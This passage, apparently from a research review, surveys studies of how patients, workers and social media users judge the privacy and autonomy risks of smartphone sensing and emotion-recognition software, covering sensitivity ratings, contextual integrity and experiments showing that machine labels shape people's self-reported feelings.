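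Forty-three of the 58 participants acknowledged possible privacy concerns. Seven reacted strongly, calling the system "scary", "intrusive" or "offensive". One compared it to wearing a wire and another to being "tagged by the police". Most of the seven said nothing would change their minds, although one grew more enthusiastic during the interview as she thought about the benefits.

Twenty-five participants had minimal concerns. This group must overlap with the 43, and some people plainly could see why others might object without minding much themselves. Not all of them explained why they were unconcerned, but those who did gave four kinds of reason:

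- The data would serve a good purpose.
- The data were not very personal and could not hurt anyone.
- Phones and watches already collect this sort of information, so it was nothing new.
- They had nothing to hide.

The last two reasons closely match those of the untroubled social media users in the Michigan study, although the country, illness and technology were different. People who are comfortable because they have "nothing to hide" may not stay comfortable, though. One participant who used that phrase also said they would have refused the sensing when they were taking drugs. Their answer reflected their present circumstances, which can change while the phone is still recording.

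Location caused more unease than any other type of data. Twenty participants were wary of it, including some who accepted the rest of the system. One had nothing to hide but disliked "the idea of somebody being able to say oh she's in Tescos". For her, location tracking was invasive even without a leak or harmful use of the data.

For some, location tracking also resembled a symptom. One man said that in earlier years he would have thought "they're spying on me". A device that tracks people's location does not help them dismiss a false belief that they are being followed. Others liked the idea of being watched. One said it would feel like "being watched over", which would be good for them. Several had gone missing during an episode and thought that precise location data could have reassured their families or helped them piece together where they had been. Half of those who commented on precision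 preferred the system to record their exact location.

The participants' unease had much to do with who would see their data. In studies of the general public and people with depression, participants would usually rather share sensor data with clinicians than with anyone else. Some people with psychosis felt the opposite, because they expected clinicians to disapprove of a disrupted sleep pattern, a Saturday in the pub or a visit to a dealer. Eisner and colleagues point out that these clinicians can sometimes legally restrict a patient's freedom. A system that reports to them therefore differs from a wellness app, even if both collect the same data.

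Several people who rejected automatic sharing were willing to show a clinician the same information at an appointment. One contrasted this with "stealing information". The clinician would learn much the same thing either way, so this strongly supports the idea that people mind losing the choice of what to tell.

The sample was unusually large for an interview study, and people with psychosis helped to design the study and analyse the results. But every participant was in touch with mental health services, or had been recently, and was well enough to be interviewed. People who avoid services because they fear being watched would have been hard to recruit.

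### What people who had recovered from depression said

*Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression* (Coenen, Maerevoet et al., 2025) reports on three focus groups in Ghent, Belgium, with 17 people who had recovered from depression. Fourteen were women, all were White and the average age was just under 28. For two days beforehand, participants used an app that asked about their mood six times a day. The app did no passive sensing, so they had to imagine what being tracked by sensors would be like.

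Participants found passive tracking more of a burden on their privacy and active tracking more of a burden on their emotions. They again considered location among the most sensitive data, followed by the kinds of app they used. Many said that answering the mood questions made them feel worse or reminded them of an illness they wanted to leave behind. Using sensors instead would spare them the questions but would collect the data they most wanted to keep private.

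Participants resisted sensors partly because they doubted their relevance. Unlike a question about mood, a record of someone's movements has no obvious connection to depression. Participants said they would be less reluctant if the benefit were explained, and the more sensitive the data, the more they wanted to understand the link. Coenen and colleagues caution that explanations can also increase reluctance by drawing attention to risks people had not noticed.

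The participants asked for control over which data the app tracked and who could see them. Drawing on earlier survey research, Coenen and colleagues add that a button to pause tracking might help, and one participant in Eisner and colleagues' study asked for one.

Prediction was the app's main purpose for this group, and they were more open to it than the social media users had been. They believed they could recognise a relapse themselves, but some thought that software might notice sooner. They worried about how being told would affect them. A warning that their sleep was deteriorating might keep them awake, and news that their mood was falling might make it fall. Some did not want to see their results and preferred to have a professional explain them. Others dreaded having a professional confront them with the data.

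Many also said they would use the app only when they felt depressed and delete it once they were better. A tool for detecting relapse has to run while people are well, so deleting it then could make it fail even if nobody objected to the sensors.

King, Lebert and colleagues (2022) came closer than either of these patient studies to asking about a system whose main job was to infer everyday emotions. For *Characterizing User Experiences With an SMS Text Messaging–Based mHealth Intervention*, they interviewed 14 subscribers to Cope Notes, an American service that texts supportive messages at random times. They described a possible companion app that would use the phone's sensors to detect when someone was upset or stressed and send a message at that moment. Ten people reacted positively and nine had concerns about the data collection, so several must have felt both. Six objected to particular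 sensors, such as the microphone or the call log, but only two opposed the app outright.

Half of the subscribers thought that other people would worry about privacy. "It's a little big brother-y, I think is what people think," one said. They may have been guessing accurately about others or politely expressing their own doubts. The sample favours acceptance because the subscribers were volunteers who already used a mental health service on their phones, and the app offered them something they valued.

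### Whether unease leads people to refuse

Several of Andalibi and Buss's participants said they would post less, post more vaguely or delete their accounts if they knew a site was detecting their emotions. The researchers did not treat these statements as predictions of what participants would do. One participant explained why she would probably stay on Facebook: "Too many friends on there". People may keep using something they find invasive because leaving would be worse for them.

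Wyant, Moshontz and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptability of Personal Sensing Among People With Alcohol Use Disorder*, measured what people actually agreed to share. They recruited adults in Wisconsin who had stopped drinking between one and eight weeks earlier, and asked for three months of data, including continuous location, records of calls and texts, and the full content of text messages. Of 192 eligible people, 191 consented. A week later 169 returned to enrol, 154 stayed for at least a month and 133 provided data for all three months.

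The researchers also asked participants to rate each method. The table shows their answers converted to a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means undecided and a higher number always means people found the method more acceptable.

| Data | Participants who provided any | Rating for dislike | Rating for willingness to continue for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 154 of 154 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Call and text records | 154 of 154 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
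| Content of text messages | 153 of 154 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Short questionnaires, four times a day | 154 of 154 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Daily voice diary | 151 of 154 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Location tracking was the least disliked item in the table, although it had worried people so much in the interviews with patients. Overall, participants disliked passive and active methods about equally, and were slightly more willing to continue with the passive ones. The voice diary did worst. People recorded it on only about half of the days, and many mentioned privacy, which may have meant finding somewhere to talk aloud without being overheard. The effort and awkwardness of taking part seem to have mattered more to people using these methods than they do to people who only imagine being tracked.

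About one in five participants disliked giving access to their text messages, a sizeable minority that averages hide. Nearly all of them gave access anyway, so consent does not show that someone is comfortable.

Several features of the study may explain why acceptance was so high. Participants could earn $10 a month for location data and $15 for calls and texts, plus $99 for finishing the study, and a quarter of them had incomes below the US poverty level. The researchers were from a university, and several participants said they trusted the team to protect their data. The study excluded people with severe symptoms of psychosis or paranoia, who might have been the most disturbed by the tracking. Participants could also turn off location tracking for short periods or delete messages before the researchers copied them. Wyant and colleagues could not tell how often anyone did this, so some people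 may have protected their privacy while appearing to comply. Eleven of the 192 participants left because of the sensing or the demands of the study, but another 31 dropped out without giving a reason.

Boonstra and colleagues' smaller trial had similar results. Ten of the 13 people who completed its final survey were comfortable with location tracking. But 32 people had installed the app, all from a register of research volunteers. Four of the 13 said they took part because they wanted to help.

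The privacy paradox is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. One explanation is that people trade privacy for something they want. Another is that they don't know enough about the risks to act on their concerns. The second is especially relevant to the study by Wyant and colleagues, in which participants agreed to share their location and messages without seeing what software could infer from them. The researchers were collecting raw data for a future algorithm. They told participants that the algorithm might one day monitor the risk of relapse, but not how it would use each type of data.

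*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants became less comfortable granting apps permission to collect smartphone data after seeing what AI could infer from it. Even so, 28% said they would not change their behaviour, and about a quarter of those said they were already careful. Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference distressing. Someone whose experience of emotion recognition is generally pleasant may still wish the system had never made a particular inference.

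Passive sensing is also easy to forget, which makes it harder to tell from continued use whether people are uneasy about it. One of Wyant and colleagues' participants wrote that the tracking was "not a big deal" because they had forgotten about it. A volunteer in the Australian trial also forgot about the tracking most of the time, but said that forgetting it was what made them slightly uncomfortable.

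## How sensitive people judge emotion data to be

Information is sensitive when it could do serious harm if the wrong people obtained it, and so needs more protection than ordinary personal details. Sensitivity is separate from whether collecting the information was invasive. A patient who agrees to a blood test hasn't had their privacy invaded, but the result is still sensitive. Similarly, someone can be happy for a watch to monitor their stress and still want strict limits on who sees the record.

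Lawmakers and privacy researchers already treat several kinds of information as sensitive, including health and genetic data, religious beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation and union membership. Roemmich (2025), in *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, argues that people should have a right to keep their emotions private and to be free from emotional manipulation. In US surveys, people tend to rate emotion data as sensitive, but their comfort with a system that infers their emotions seems to depend more on who receives the inference and how much they trust that recipient.

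### The argument for special treatment

The case for treating emotion data as special rests on four claims: emotions are intimate, they reveal how people behave, others can use them to influence people, and inferring them exposes things people never chose to disclose.

The claim that emotion data is intimate has the most direct support. One of Andalibi and Buss's interviewees compared it to a therapist's notes, and larger surveys also suggest that people consider it sensitive. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked 685 US adults how sensitive various kinds of information would be if held by an employer or a health care provider. In a sample chosen to represent the US population, the median rating for emotional information held by an employer was higher than for genetic information, health information or union membership. For emotional information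 held by a health care provider, the median was higher than for health information, biometric data, and political or religious beliefs.

A second sample consisted of people of colour, people with experience of mental illness, and transgender and non-binary people. They rated emotional information as the least sensitive kind of data for an employer to hold but the most sensitive for a health care provider. Participants in both samples had just judged 56 descriptions of software detecting their emotions, which may have made emotional information seem more worrying than data they hadn't been thinking about.

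One objection is that people often show their emotions in public, blushing, sighing and frowning in front of strangers. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has raised a similar objection about CCTV and technologies that read brain activity. He asks why a camera recording a street would violate anyone's privacy if a person watching the same street from a window does not. Prégent considers how this challenge applies to emotion recognition. Ryberg's critics Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold point out that the state has coercive power and that institutions can monitor people systematically and keep the records. Ryberg replies that this does not show how the camera violates anyone's privacy.

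Prégent answers that people read emotions as part of a shared interaction, whereas software diagnoses them from data points. Small improvements from one version to the next can add up to a different practice, much as the mobile phone became a pocket computer on which calls are a minor function.

In Prégent's account, emotional privacy requires "expressive ability", meaning that people can still manage how readable their feelings are to a given audience. It does not require them to keep their feelings hidden. A system that made everyone's feelings readable all the time would destroy expressive ability. Prégent holds that this would violate a moral right, though other considerations could outweigh that right.

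This argument is about "fully functional" emotion recognition, which Prégent assumes has already become a different practice. A watch that can't distinguish a first date from a bad meeting hasn't reached that point. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about where the technology may lead, but it gives less support to the claim that today's stress scores violate a moral right.

Emotions affect what people notice, decide and do, and Roemmich suggests that inferring them could therefore reveal new things about a person. For example, an employer who learned that a worker becomes anxious before every meeting with one manager could guess which meetings the worker will try to avoid.

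Location data can reveal behaviour more directly than emotion data. If someone's phone is every Tuesday evening at an address where a support group for alcoholics meets, its location data reveal a habit, a probable illness and next Tuesday's plans. Health records and purchases can be just as revealing. Emotion data are therefore not unique in this respect, but that doesn't make them harmless. Many people consider location and health data sensitive too, so the similarity is a reason to protect all of them.

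Emotion data can also help someone influence a person, since anyone who knows when you are lonely knows when to offer you something. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (2024), which covers the views of UK adults, uses "emotional AI" to mean technology that both reads emotions and reacts to them. The same system may therefore detect a good moment to influence someone and act on it.

Critics can reply that advertisers can influence people using only their browsing history, and that some influence is welcome. A watch that offers a breathing exercise at a stressful moment is meant to change how the wearer feels, often with the wearer's approval. The possibility of influence is therefore a clearer reason to limit particular uses of emotion data than to give the data special protection regardless of use.

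The claim about disclosure concerns the gap between what people feel and what they show. Roemmich draws on the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who used the term "emotional labour" for the work of managing one's feelings to suit an employer. Hochschild described an "inner jewel" of private feeling that even a controlling employer cannot see. For example, a waiter who smiles at a rude customer, as the job requires, can keep his irritation private. Software that claims to tell genuine emotions from displayed ones would take away that privacy.

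A retailer might likewise infer a pregnancy from a shopping basket, and a phone company might infer an affair from location records. These objections show that other kinds of data share the same properties, but not that emotion data lack them. It is therefore reasonable to group emotion data with health and location data, without necessarily ranking them higher.

### Whether a wrong inference reveals anything

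A more difficult objection is that emotion inferences are often wrong. If software labels a contented person "likely depressed", nobody has learned a secret about them, so inaccuracy would protect their privacy.

The usual reply is that others can still believe a wrong label and act on it. If an employer's software wrongly marks a worker as depressed, a manager who believes the label may pass the worker over for promotion, just as if it were true. The worker will find the label hard to disprove, since emotions have no ground truth to check it against. In UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025), the Michigan researcher Alexis Shore Ingber says that emotion AI raises serious privacy concerns even if its inferences are inaccurate. Roemmich likewise argues that workers who believe a system can read their minds suffer consequences whether or not it can.

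The reply is convincing, but it changes the complaint, because a correct inference exposes something true, while a wrong one does damage like a false rumour. Someone could accept that both are harmful and still say that only exposure is a loss of privacy. In practice the distinction may not matter much, because restricting who can make, see and act on emotion inferences would guard against both. The technical privacy methods reviewed in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Shore Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) may limit who sees a label, but they cannot stop a recipient from believing it.

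Better software would not solve the problem either. Roemmich points out that greater accuracy could reduce the damage that mistaken labels do to people's reputations, but could also make surveillance more thorough. Workers might then have more to fear from correct labels.

### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends more on where information goes and under what conditions than on what kind of information it is. Any list of sensitive data, by contrast, is based on the assumption that some kinds of information need protection in every context. A patient who tells a doctor about panic attacks loses no privacy, but would if the doctor passed the same information to the patient's employer.

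To describe a flow of information, the theory uses five features:

- the type of information, such as a history of panic attacks;
- the subject, here the patient;
- the sender, who may be the patient or the doctor;
- the recipient, who may be the doctor or the employer;
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions of the flow, such as confidentiality.

Every setting has norms about which information flows are acceptable, and changing one feature of a flow can make it a violation. But breaking a norm isn't always wrong, since norms can be out of date. Evaluating a new flow requires identifying the interests at stake, weighing the benefits and risks, and asking whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. For example, a clinic that started screening patients' voices for depression would break with current expectations, but the screening might be justified if it improved care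 and did not make patients afraid to speak.

Emotion recognition fits this scheme awkwardly, because nobody sends the information in the ordinary sense. The patient provides a voice recording and the software turns it into the label "likely depressed". Roemmich and Andalibi therefore treat the software, together with its input data, as the sender. They also propose adding purpose as a sixth feature, because two flows can differ only in their purpose. This may be partly a matter of labelling, since Roemmich notes that people who apply the theory often count purpose as one of the conditions of transmission.

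A more serious criticism is that existing norms may suit some people better than others. If doctors have long dismissed what a group of patients tell them, those patients may welcome a new source of evidence that others see as a breach of trust. Roemmich and Andalibi therefore recruited their second sample partly to find out whether groups with less power judge the same flows differently.

### What patients and workers were comfortable with

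The representative sample had 300 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and race. The second sample, which Roemmich and Andalibi call "minoritized", had 385. Everyone in both samples came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and answered between October 2021 and February 2022.

Each participant rated 56 scenarios on a slider from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). The scenarios combined two settings (work and health care), two kinds of input data and 14 purposes. In a typical health care scenario, participants imagined being a patient whose health care provider used a computer program to detect their emotional states. The program would analyse what they said and how they said it, "recorded from your daily activities and device use", to diagnose mental illness earlier. The health care scenarios therefore described the tracking of everyday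 life rather than a test during an appointment.

Comfort averaged 49.7 for health care and 32.5 for work in the representative sample, and 50.0 and 32.6 in the minoritized sample. The standard deviation for health care was about 32, larger than the 29 that would result if answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, so many participants must have been close to one end of the scale or the other rather than neutral.

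Roemmich and Andalibi then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each factor changes comfort when the others stay the same. The table shows some of the results for health care. Each number is the difference in comfort between that purpose and a baseline purpose, which was to give the provider insights into patients' wellbeing. A dagger marks results that could easily be due to chance, by the usual 5% standard.

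| Factor in the health care scenarios | Representative sample | Minoritized sample |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurological disorders earlier | +2.19 | +3.47 |
| Inferring a risk of self-harm | −0.27† | −1.10† |
| Diagnosing mental illness earlier | −1.98 | −0.55† |
| Alerting the provider when a patient may need support | −3.89 | −2.09 |
| Inferring each patient's mental health | −5.52 | −4.72 |
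| Developing automated therapy, such as a chatbot | −7.91 | −7.88 |
| Speech or text instead of facial images | +4.13 | +5.35 |
| Each extra point of trust in the provider | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Each extra point of perceived sensitivity | −0.10† | −0.11 |

Because every participant rated every purpose, the average comfort with each one can be calculated from these differences and the overall average. In the representative sample, health care purposes ranged from about 44 for automated therapy to about 54 for diagnosing neurological disorders. Workplace purposes all scored lower, from about 28 for inferring an individual's mental health to about 38 for inferring whether someone might harm others.

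The setting also affected how people judged particular purposes. Inferring mental health only for a group, without identifying individuals, raised comfort at work by 2.63 points but lowered it in health care by 4.32. Workers may feel safer if their employer sees only an average, whereas patients gain little from a doctor who knows only how patients feel in general. Automated therapy was rated lowest in health care. At work it was rated slightly above the baseline, but that difference could be due to chance. Patients may have seen a chatbot as a replacement for a person, while workers may have seen it as an extra. The ratings can't confirm these explanations.

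Inferring a risk of self-harm was among the more acceptable purposes in the workplace, but in health care it was no more acceptable than the baseline. To explain this, Roemmich and Andalibi cite written comments from some participants who worried that a mistaken inference could lead to involuntary commitment. An employer usually cannot have someone committed, but a health care provider may be able to start the process.

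Participants were more comfortable with analysis of speech or text than of facial expressions. The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its results table and Roemmich's later thesis both show this difference. Roemmich and Andalibi suggest that people are particularly wary of facial recognition. They put spoken and written words in one category, so the result cannot show whether people mind a microphone more than software that reads their messages. The study did not cover heart rate or other signals from wearables.

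Participants had to assume that they had consented and that the employer or provider would not share their information with anyone unless the scenario mentioned it. Many of the purposes also implied a benefit. People might be less comfortable with real systems, which may offer weaker guarantees. But participants also had to assume that the recipient would keep the data indefinitely, and a promise to delete them might have raised the scores.

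The ratings of automated therapy may be more outdated than the others. Participants gave them before ChatGPT was released, when few people had held a long conversation with a chatbot. Experience with chatbots since then could have made automated therapy more or less acceptable to people.

### Trust and perceived sensitivity

Trust made a larger difference to comfort than any of the purposes. Participants rated their trust in how a health care provider would handle sensitive information from 0 to 100. For two people in the representative sample who differ only in trust among the factors in the model, the model predicts that the one with a trust rating 40 points higher will be about 18 points more comfortable (40 × 0.44 = 17.6). The largest gap between any two health care purposes was about 10 points.

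By contrast, rating emotion data as 40 points more sensitive predicts only about 4 points less comfort in health care, and that result is just short of statistically significant in the representative sample. At work, the same 40-point difference predicts about 12 points less comfort.

This helps explain how people can consider emotion data highly sensitive and still be willing to share them. Participants rated emotional information as more sensitive when health care providers had it than when employers did, yet they were more comfortable with providers inferring it.

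These results don't prove that increasing people's trust would make them more comfortable. Participants rated their trust after the scenarios, using the same kind of slider, so people who tend to give high ratings may have done so for both trust and comfort. Trust can also be misplaced, as users of some companies that shared mental health data have found, and increasing it without making the system safer makes people easier to harm.

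Comfort also depended more on who was asked than on the purpose or input in the scenario. In the representative sample, about 72% of the variation in comfort was between participants, and the other 28% was within each participant's own answers.

On average, people were more comfortable with the health care scenarios than with the work scenarios. The regression results make patients look less comfortable than workers because the intercept, the starting value to which the model adds the other effects, is 28.9 for health care and 36.6 for work. Roemmich and Andalibi call these figures baseline comfort and use them to predict comfort for each purpose. But the intercept is the predicted comfort of a white man with a degree and no mental illness who scores zero on trust, perceived sensitivity and general privacy concern, and hardly anyone fits that description.

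The paper was still under review at a journal when Roemmich completed the thesis in 2025. Some numbers in its text disagree with its tables, and the results here come from the tables.

### Other settings, emotions and recipients

In a broader US survey, Andalibi, Shore Ingber and their colleagues asked nearly 600 people about emotion recognition in 11 settings, including schools, cars, children's toys and border control. According to UMSI News, comfort was again highest for health care, but the researchers still described it as low. Respondents were especially uneasy about social media, job interviews and consumer research.

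The two surveys' agreement is useful because one compared health care only with work, while the other covered 14 purposes. It is not fully independent evidence, since Andalibi worked on both. Even though health care ranked first, its average rating in the survey of 14 purposes was almost exactly halfway between very uncomfortable and very comfortable.

In the broader survey, people were also somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness and surprise than other emotions. This preference is unfortunate for mental health tracking, which is most useful when it detects distress. Roemmich and Andalibi told participants only that the software might detect any of a range of states, from calmness to depression, so their averages may combine quite different reactions. For example, a person might not mind a phone detecting that they are cheerful but hate it detecting that they are afraid.

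Health care is also a broad category that could mean a therapist the patient has known for years, a hospital, or a company running an app on a doctor's behalf. *Distinguishing Emotion AI* (2025) lists the recipient of emotion data among the factors that shape perceptions, along with the input data and the person's identity. Many of the people with psychosis whom Eisner and colleagues interviewed were wary of clinicians in particular, and an average for "your health care provider" doesn't show that kind of objection.

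### Differences between groups

UMSI News reports that marginalised groups, such as minorities and people with disabilities, were significantly less comfortable with emotion AI. It also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in public spaces and job interviews. Both statements can be true only if views differ among the groups it calls marginalised.

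The study of patients and workers shows the same thing. Roemmich and Andalibi often describe the minoritized sample as seeing a greater invasion of privacy, but this rests largely on predictions built from the intercepts, and the two samples' actual averages were almost identical. The samples also overlapped in makeup. About half of the minoritized sample was white, since people could qualify through experience of mental illness or through gender, and more than a third of the representative sample had experience of mental illness. However, the minoritized sample was much younger.

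Comparing groups within each sample is more informative. The table shows how comfort differed between people with the same level of trust, perceived sensitivity and so on. Again, a dagger marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Group and comparison | Health care, representative | Health care, minoritized | Work, representative | Work, minoritized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people, compared with white people | +10.65 | +6.66 | +5.64† | +7.38 |
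| Asian people, compared with white people | +3.33† | −3.90† | −3.15† | −8.05 |
| Trans or non-binary people, compared with men | −6.26† | −15.32 | −0.63† | −4.63† |
| Women, compared with men | −1.52† | −0.07† | −2.99† | −0.06† |
| People in treatment for mental illness, compared with people with none | +3.69† | +1.70† | +6.47 | −0.79† |

Black participants were more comfortable than white participants in both health care samples. Roemmich and Andalibi suggest that Black participants may underestimate the risks, see greater benefits, or both. The possibility that they see greater benefits deserves at least as much attention as the possibility that they underestimate the risks. *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues, 2024) analysed written answers from 395 US adults about how emotion AI might affect them as patients. According to Roemmich and Andalibi's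 summary, some participants had struggled to get providers to listen and hoped that an emotion inference would make their concerns harder to ignore. Others feared that it would reinforce a provider's biases, and some saw both possibilities.

People may report being comfortable because they see little risk, or because they need help badly enough to accept a serious one. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily show a lack of concern, especially as emotion recognition may be less accurate for people of colour. The exceptions in the broader survey also suggest that people who are comfortable with a doctor inferring their emotions may feel very differently about an interviewer or a street camera doing so.

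In the minoritized sample, Asian participants were about 8 points less comfortable than white participants with emotion recognition at work, while Black participants were about 7 points more comfortable. "People of colour" is therefore too broad a category, because combining the two groups would largely cancel out both differences. The samples were too small to say much about Latino participants, and Roemmich and Andalibi had to put Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants into a residual group.

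The largest difference was in health care, where trans and non-binary people in the minoritized sample were about 15 points less comfortable than men. That sample had at most 44 trans and non-binary people, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly −24 to −6). The representative sample had six, too few to confirm or contradict the result. The model also adjusts for trust in providers, so the overall difference in comfort would be larger if trans and non-binary participants trusted their providers less than men did. Women and men did not clearly differ in any of the four analyses.

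People with experience of mental illness are the most likely to be offered mental health tracking. They were not clearly more or less comfortable with the health care scenarios than other people. Roemmich's thesis says that people with a history of mental illness reacted more negatively, but the results table does not support this. In the workplace scenarios, people in treatment were more comfortable than people with no mental illness in the representative sample, but not in the minoritized sample.

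The health care result does not rule out that a diagnosis makes a difference. For people in treatment in the representative sample, the data are compatible with anything from about 4 points less comfort to about 11 points more. Roemmich and Andalibi also did not separate participants by diagnosis. Someone with depression who wants a doctor to see their bad weeks and someone with psychosis who fears being detained could give opposite answers that cancel out in the average.

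## How emotion recognition can reduce a person's autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to run their life by their own judgement. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, describes an autonomous person as someone who acts intentionally and can check their motives against their own beliefs and desires. People can do this even when some of their beliefs are false, but they lose autonomy when something such as indoctrination interferes with the checking.

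Emotion recognition can affect four kinds of control:

- control over what other people learn about one's feelings;
- control over how one understands one's own feelings;
- control over one's choices when someone uses one's feelings to influence them;
- control over one's treatment.

People can lose privacy without losing autonomy. A man who sets his watch to share his stress record with his wife has less privacy, but he chose the arrangement, understands it and can end it. An app could also reduce autonomy without reducing privacy in the everyday sense. It could detect loneliness without sending any data from the phone, then use that moment to offer a paid upgrade. Nobody would learn anything about the user, but the app would be using a weak moment to influence a purchase. Roemmich's idea of emotional privacy would cover this case because it includes freedom from manipulation.

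### Why an accurate reading can feel threatening

Some of the people interviewed for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) found emotion recognition more worrying the more accurate it was. "If it's not accurate, I'm probably more okay with it," one said, whereas accurate detection "feels bizarre". Another wasn't worried yet, because computers "have a hard enough time with it". A third said that greater accuracy would "freak me out more", although even an inaccurate system would feel weird.

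Grill and Andalibi looked at what participants believed about the accuracy and transparency of emotion recognition. They used the same 13 interviews with US social media users that Andalibi and Buss had reported on two years earlier, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

A correct reading of a person's emotions takes away their choice of whether, when and whom to tell. Someone who suspects they are becoming depressed may want to wait a few weeks before saying so, and may call themselves "tired" until they know what is wrong. Grill and Andalibi conclude that people want platforms to know them only on their own terms, and they propose ambiguity as a design principle. Their conclusion is partly interpretation, because participants mostly said that a less accurate system would bother them less, which is weaker than saying that they valued being hard to read.

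One participant feared that accurate emotion recognition would change people's emotions as well as expose them. If people trusted a forecast of their feelings, it could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because expecting to feel a certain way could make them feel it. The participant worried most about young people who are still learning to handle their feelings.

The same people sometimes wanted accuracy too. The woman who found accurate detection bizarre said she would be happier with accurate advertising. She would welcome useful offers while planning a wedding, but not adverts for engagement photographers after a break-up. Another woman generally preferred the software to be right, because inaccurate software might take a snarky post about her child literally and treat her as a bad parent. She admitted that her views seemed contradictory, saying "I want it when I want it". They are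 less contradictory if she wanted to decide when the software could read her emotions.

Patients may care more about accuracy than these social media users did, because someone who goes to a doctor for help usually wants the doctor to understand the problem. But they may still want to choose what to mention first.

### Hiding feelings and posting less

People keep their feelings ambiguous by masking them, for example by smiling when miserable. One of Grill and Andalibi's participants said people "brand themselves all the time on social media", so her pictures might not show her actual emotions. She and others doubted that software could detect the emotions people mask.

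How well masking works depends on what the software measures. Prégent separates intentional expressions, such as smiling at a friend one is not pleased to see, from spontaneous ones, over which people have little or no control. Blushing, sweating and changes in heartbeat, which only a sensor can detect, are usually spontaneous. People can therefore mask their feelings much more easily from a camera or in a written post than from a watch. Prégent adds that intense emotion can stop people from managing their expressions, so masking may fail when someone is most distressed.

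People can also protect themselves by posting less or leaving the platform, but only if the company tells them about the emotion recognition. One participant thought she would change her behaviour if she knew more, then added that perhaps she wouldn't, "but I would at least feel like I was making a real choice". When the detection is secret, even people who would have carried on as before lose that choice.

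People who mask their feelings or stop sharing them keep control over what the software detects, but they can lose help from other people. Someone who stops posting about a bad week avoids the platform's analysis but also misses out on friends' replies. A patient who masks their feelings from a depression tracker could also hide the illness from a clinician they would have been willing to tell.

### When a machine tells people how they feel

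In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues tested whether a machine's reading can change how people judge their own emotions. They measured electrodermal activity (changes in sweat), which Fitbit's stress feature also uses, in 64 participants. They compared three ways of presenting these data: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", and with no interpretation.

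The presentation significantly affected the emotions that participants reported. According to the summary in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025), the "stressed" version increased stress and the positive version reduced it. Participants deferred to the system even though they had ways of testing it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

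This may be because participants reported what they thought the researchers expected, because they changed their minds about what they were feeling, or because the label changed the feeling itself. Barrett's theory makes the last explanation quite plausible, since the word "stressed" on a screen is part of the context from which the brain constructs an emotion. The device would then help produce the stress it reported, and asking the wearer afterwards whether the reading was right would not reveal the problem.

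Hollis and colleagues' result is important enough to need replicating, but Dritsa and Houben mention no direct replication in their review of earlier research. They do mention related experiments, including one in which false feedback suggesting a slower heart rate reduced people's anxiety during a stressful task. A false reading can therefore help, but whoever provides it has to keep the person misinformed about their own body.

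In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) showed people readings that were unrelated to their emotions. Participants wrote about three events that had affected them in the past three days. As they typed, an "E-meter" appeared to measure how positive or negative their writing was, but it moved at random with each word of more than four letters, while drifting slowly towards one end of the scale.

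The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". One participant noticed that it rose at the words "father" and "trust" and took this as evidence that it understood them. Another excused its mistakes with "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the meter might be detecting real feelings that their words did not express. One of them had described mostly minor problems and thought the text deserved a fairly neutral score, but attributed the very negative reading to an emotionally difficult week.

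This was a pilot with 12 people. Four were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each of them tried it, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. The meter would also have moved in the right direction by chance for some participants. People who call a meter slightly accurate have not necessarily changed their view of themselves, so the 64-person experiment is better evidence on whether people do.

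Springer and colleagues relate their findings to an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Users could correct its description of them but were reluctant to, even when they disagreed with it. One user said, "That's who the system says I am." These users resemble the person with depression who trusted a questionnaire score over their own sense of how they felt.

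People do not always defer to the device, however. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise in which people who were very aware of their bodies trusted their feelings over the device and used it mainly for confirmation. Grill and Andalibi cite a study in which students raised doubts about the accuracy of emotion recognition without being asked. Someone who is unsure what they feel, which is common in depression, may have less basis for disputing a label presented with confidence, though none of these studies tested this directly.

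People who buy a tracker to find out what they feel may be inclined to believe its results, because they have already given it some authority over that question. In a survey of 188 people by Hollis and colleagues, those interested in tracking stress or mood mainly wanted to understand themselves, whereas those interested in health or productivity data mainly wanted to achieve something. Many expected the system to measure their emotions objectively.

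Explaining how the software works is an obvious remedy, but its effects vary. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that explaining a mood algorithm helped people who had no idea how it worked. People who already had a theory tended to fixate on the algorithm's flaws and lose confidence in it. Losing confidence is not necessarily bad for autonomy, since a person may have trusted a weak system too much.

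Software can also influence people by implying how they ought to feel. *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (Hollis, 2018) tested whether this does harm in two studies. Participants used an automatic stress tracker during an exam in one study and recorded their emotions in a web app for 21 days in the other. The system's stated aim was to reduce stress or make users more positive for some participants, and to provide accurate self-knowledge for others. Well-being did not differ significantly between the conditions in either study, but people given the self-knowledge goal felt more successful and engaged more with the system.

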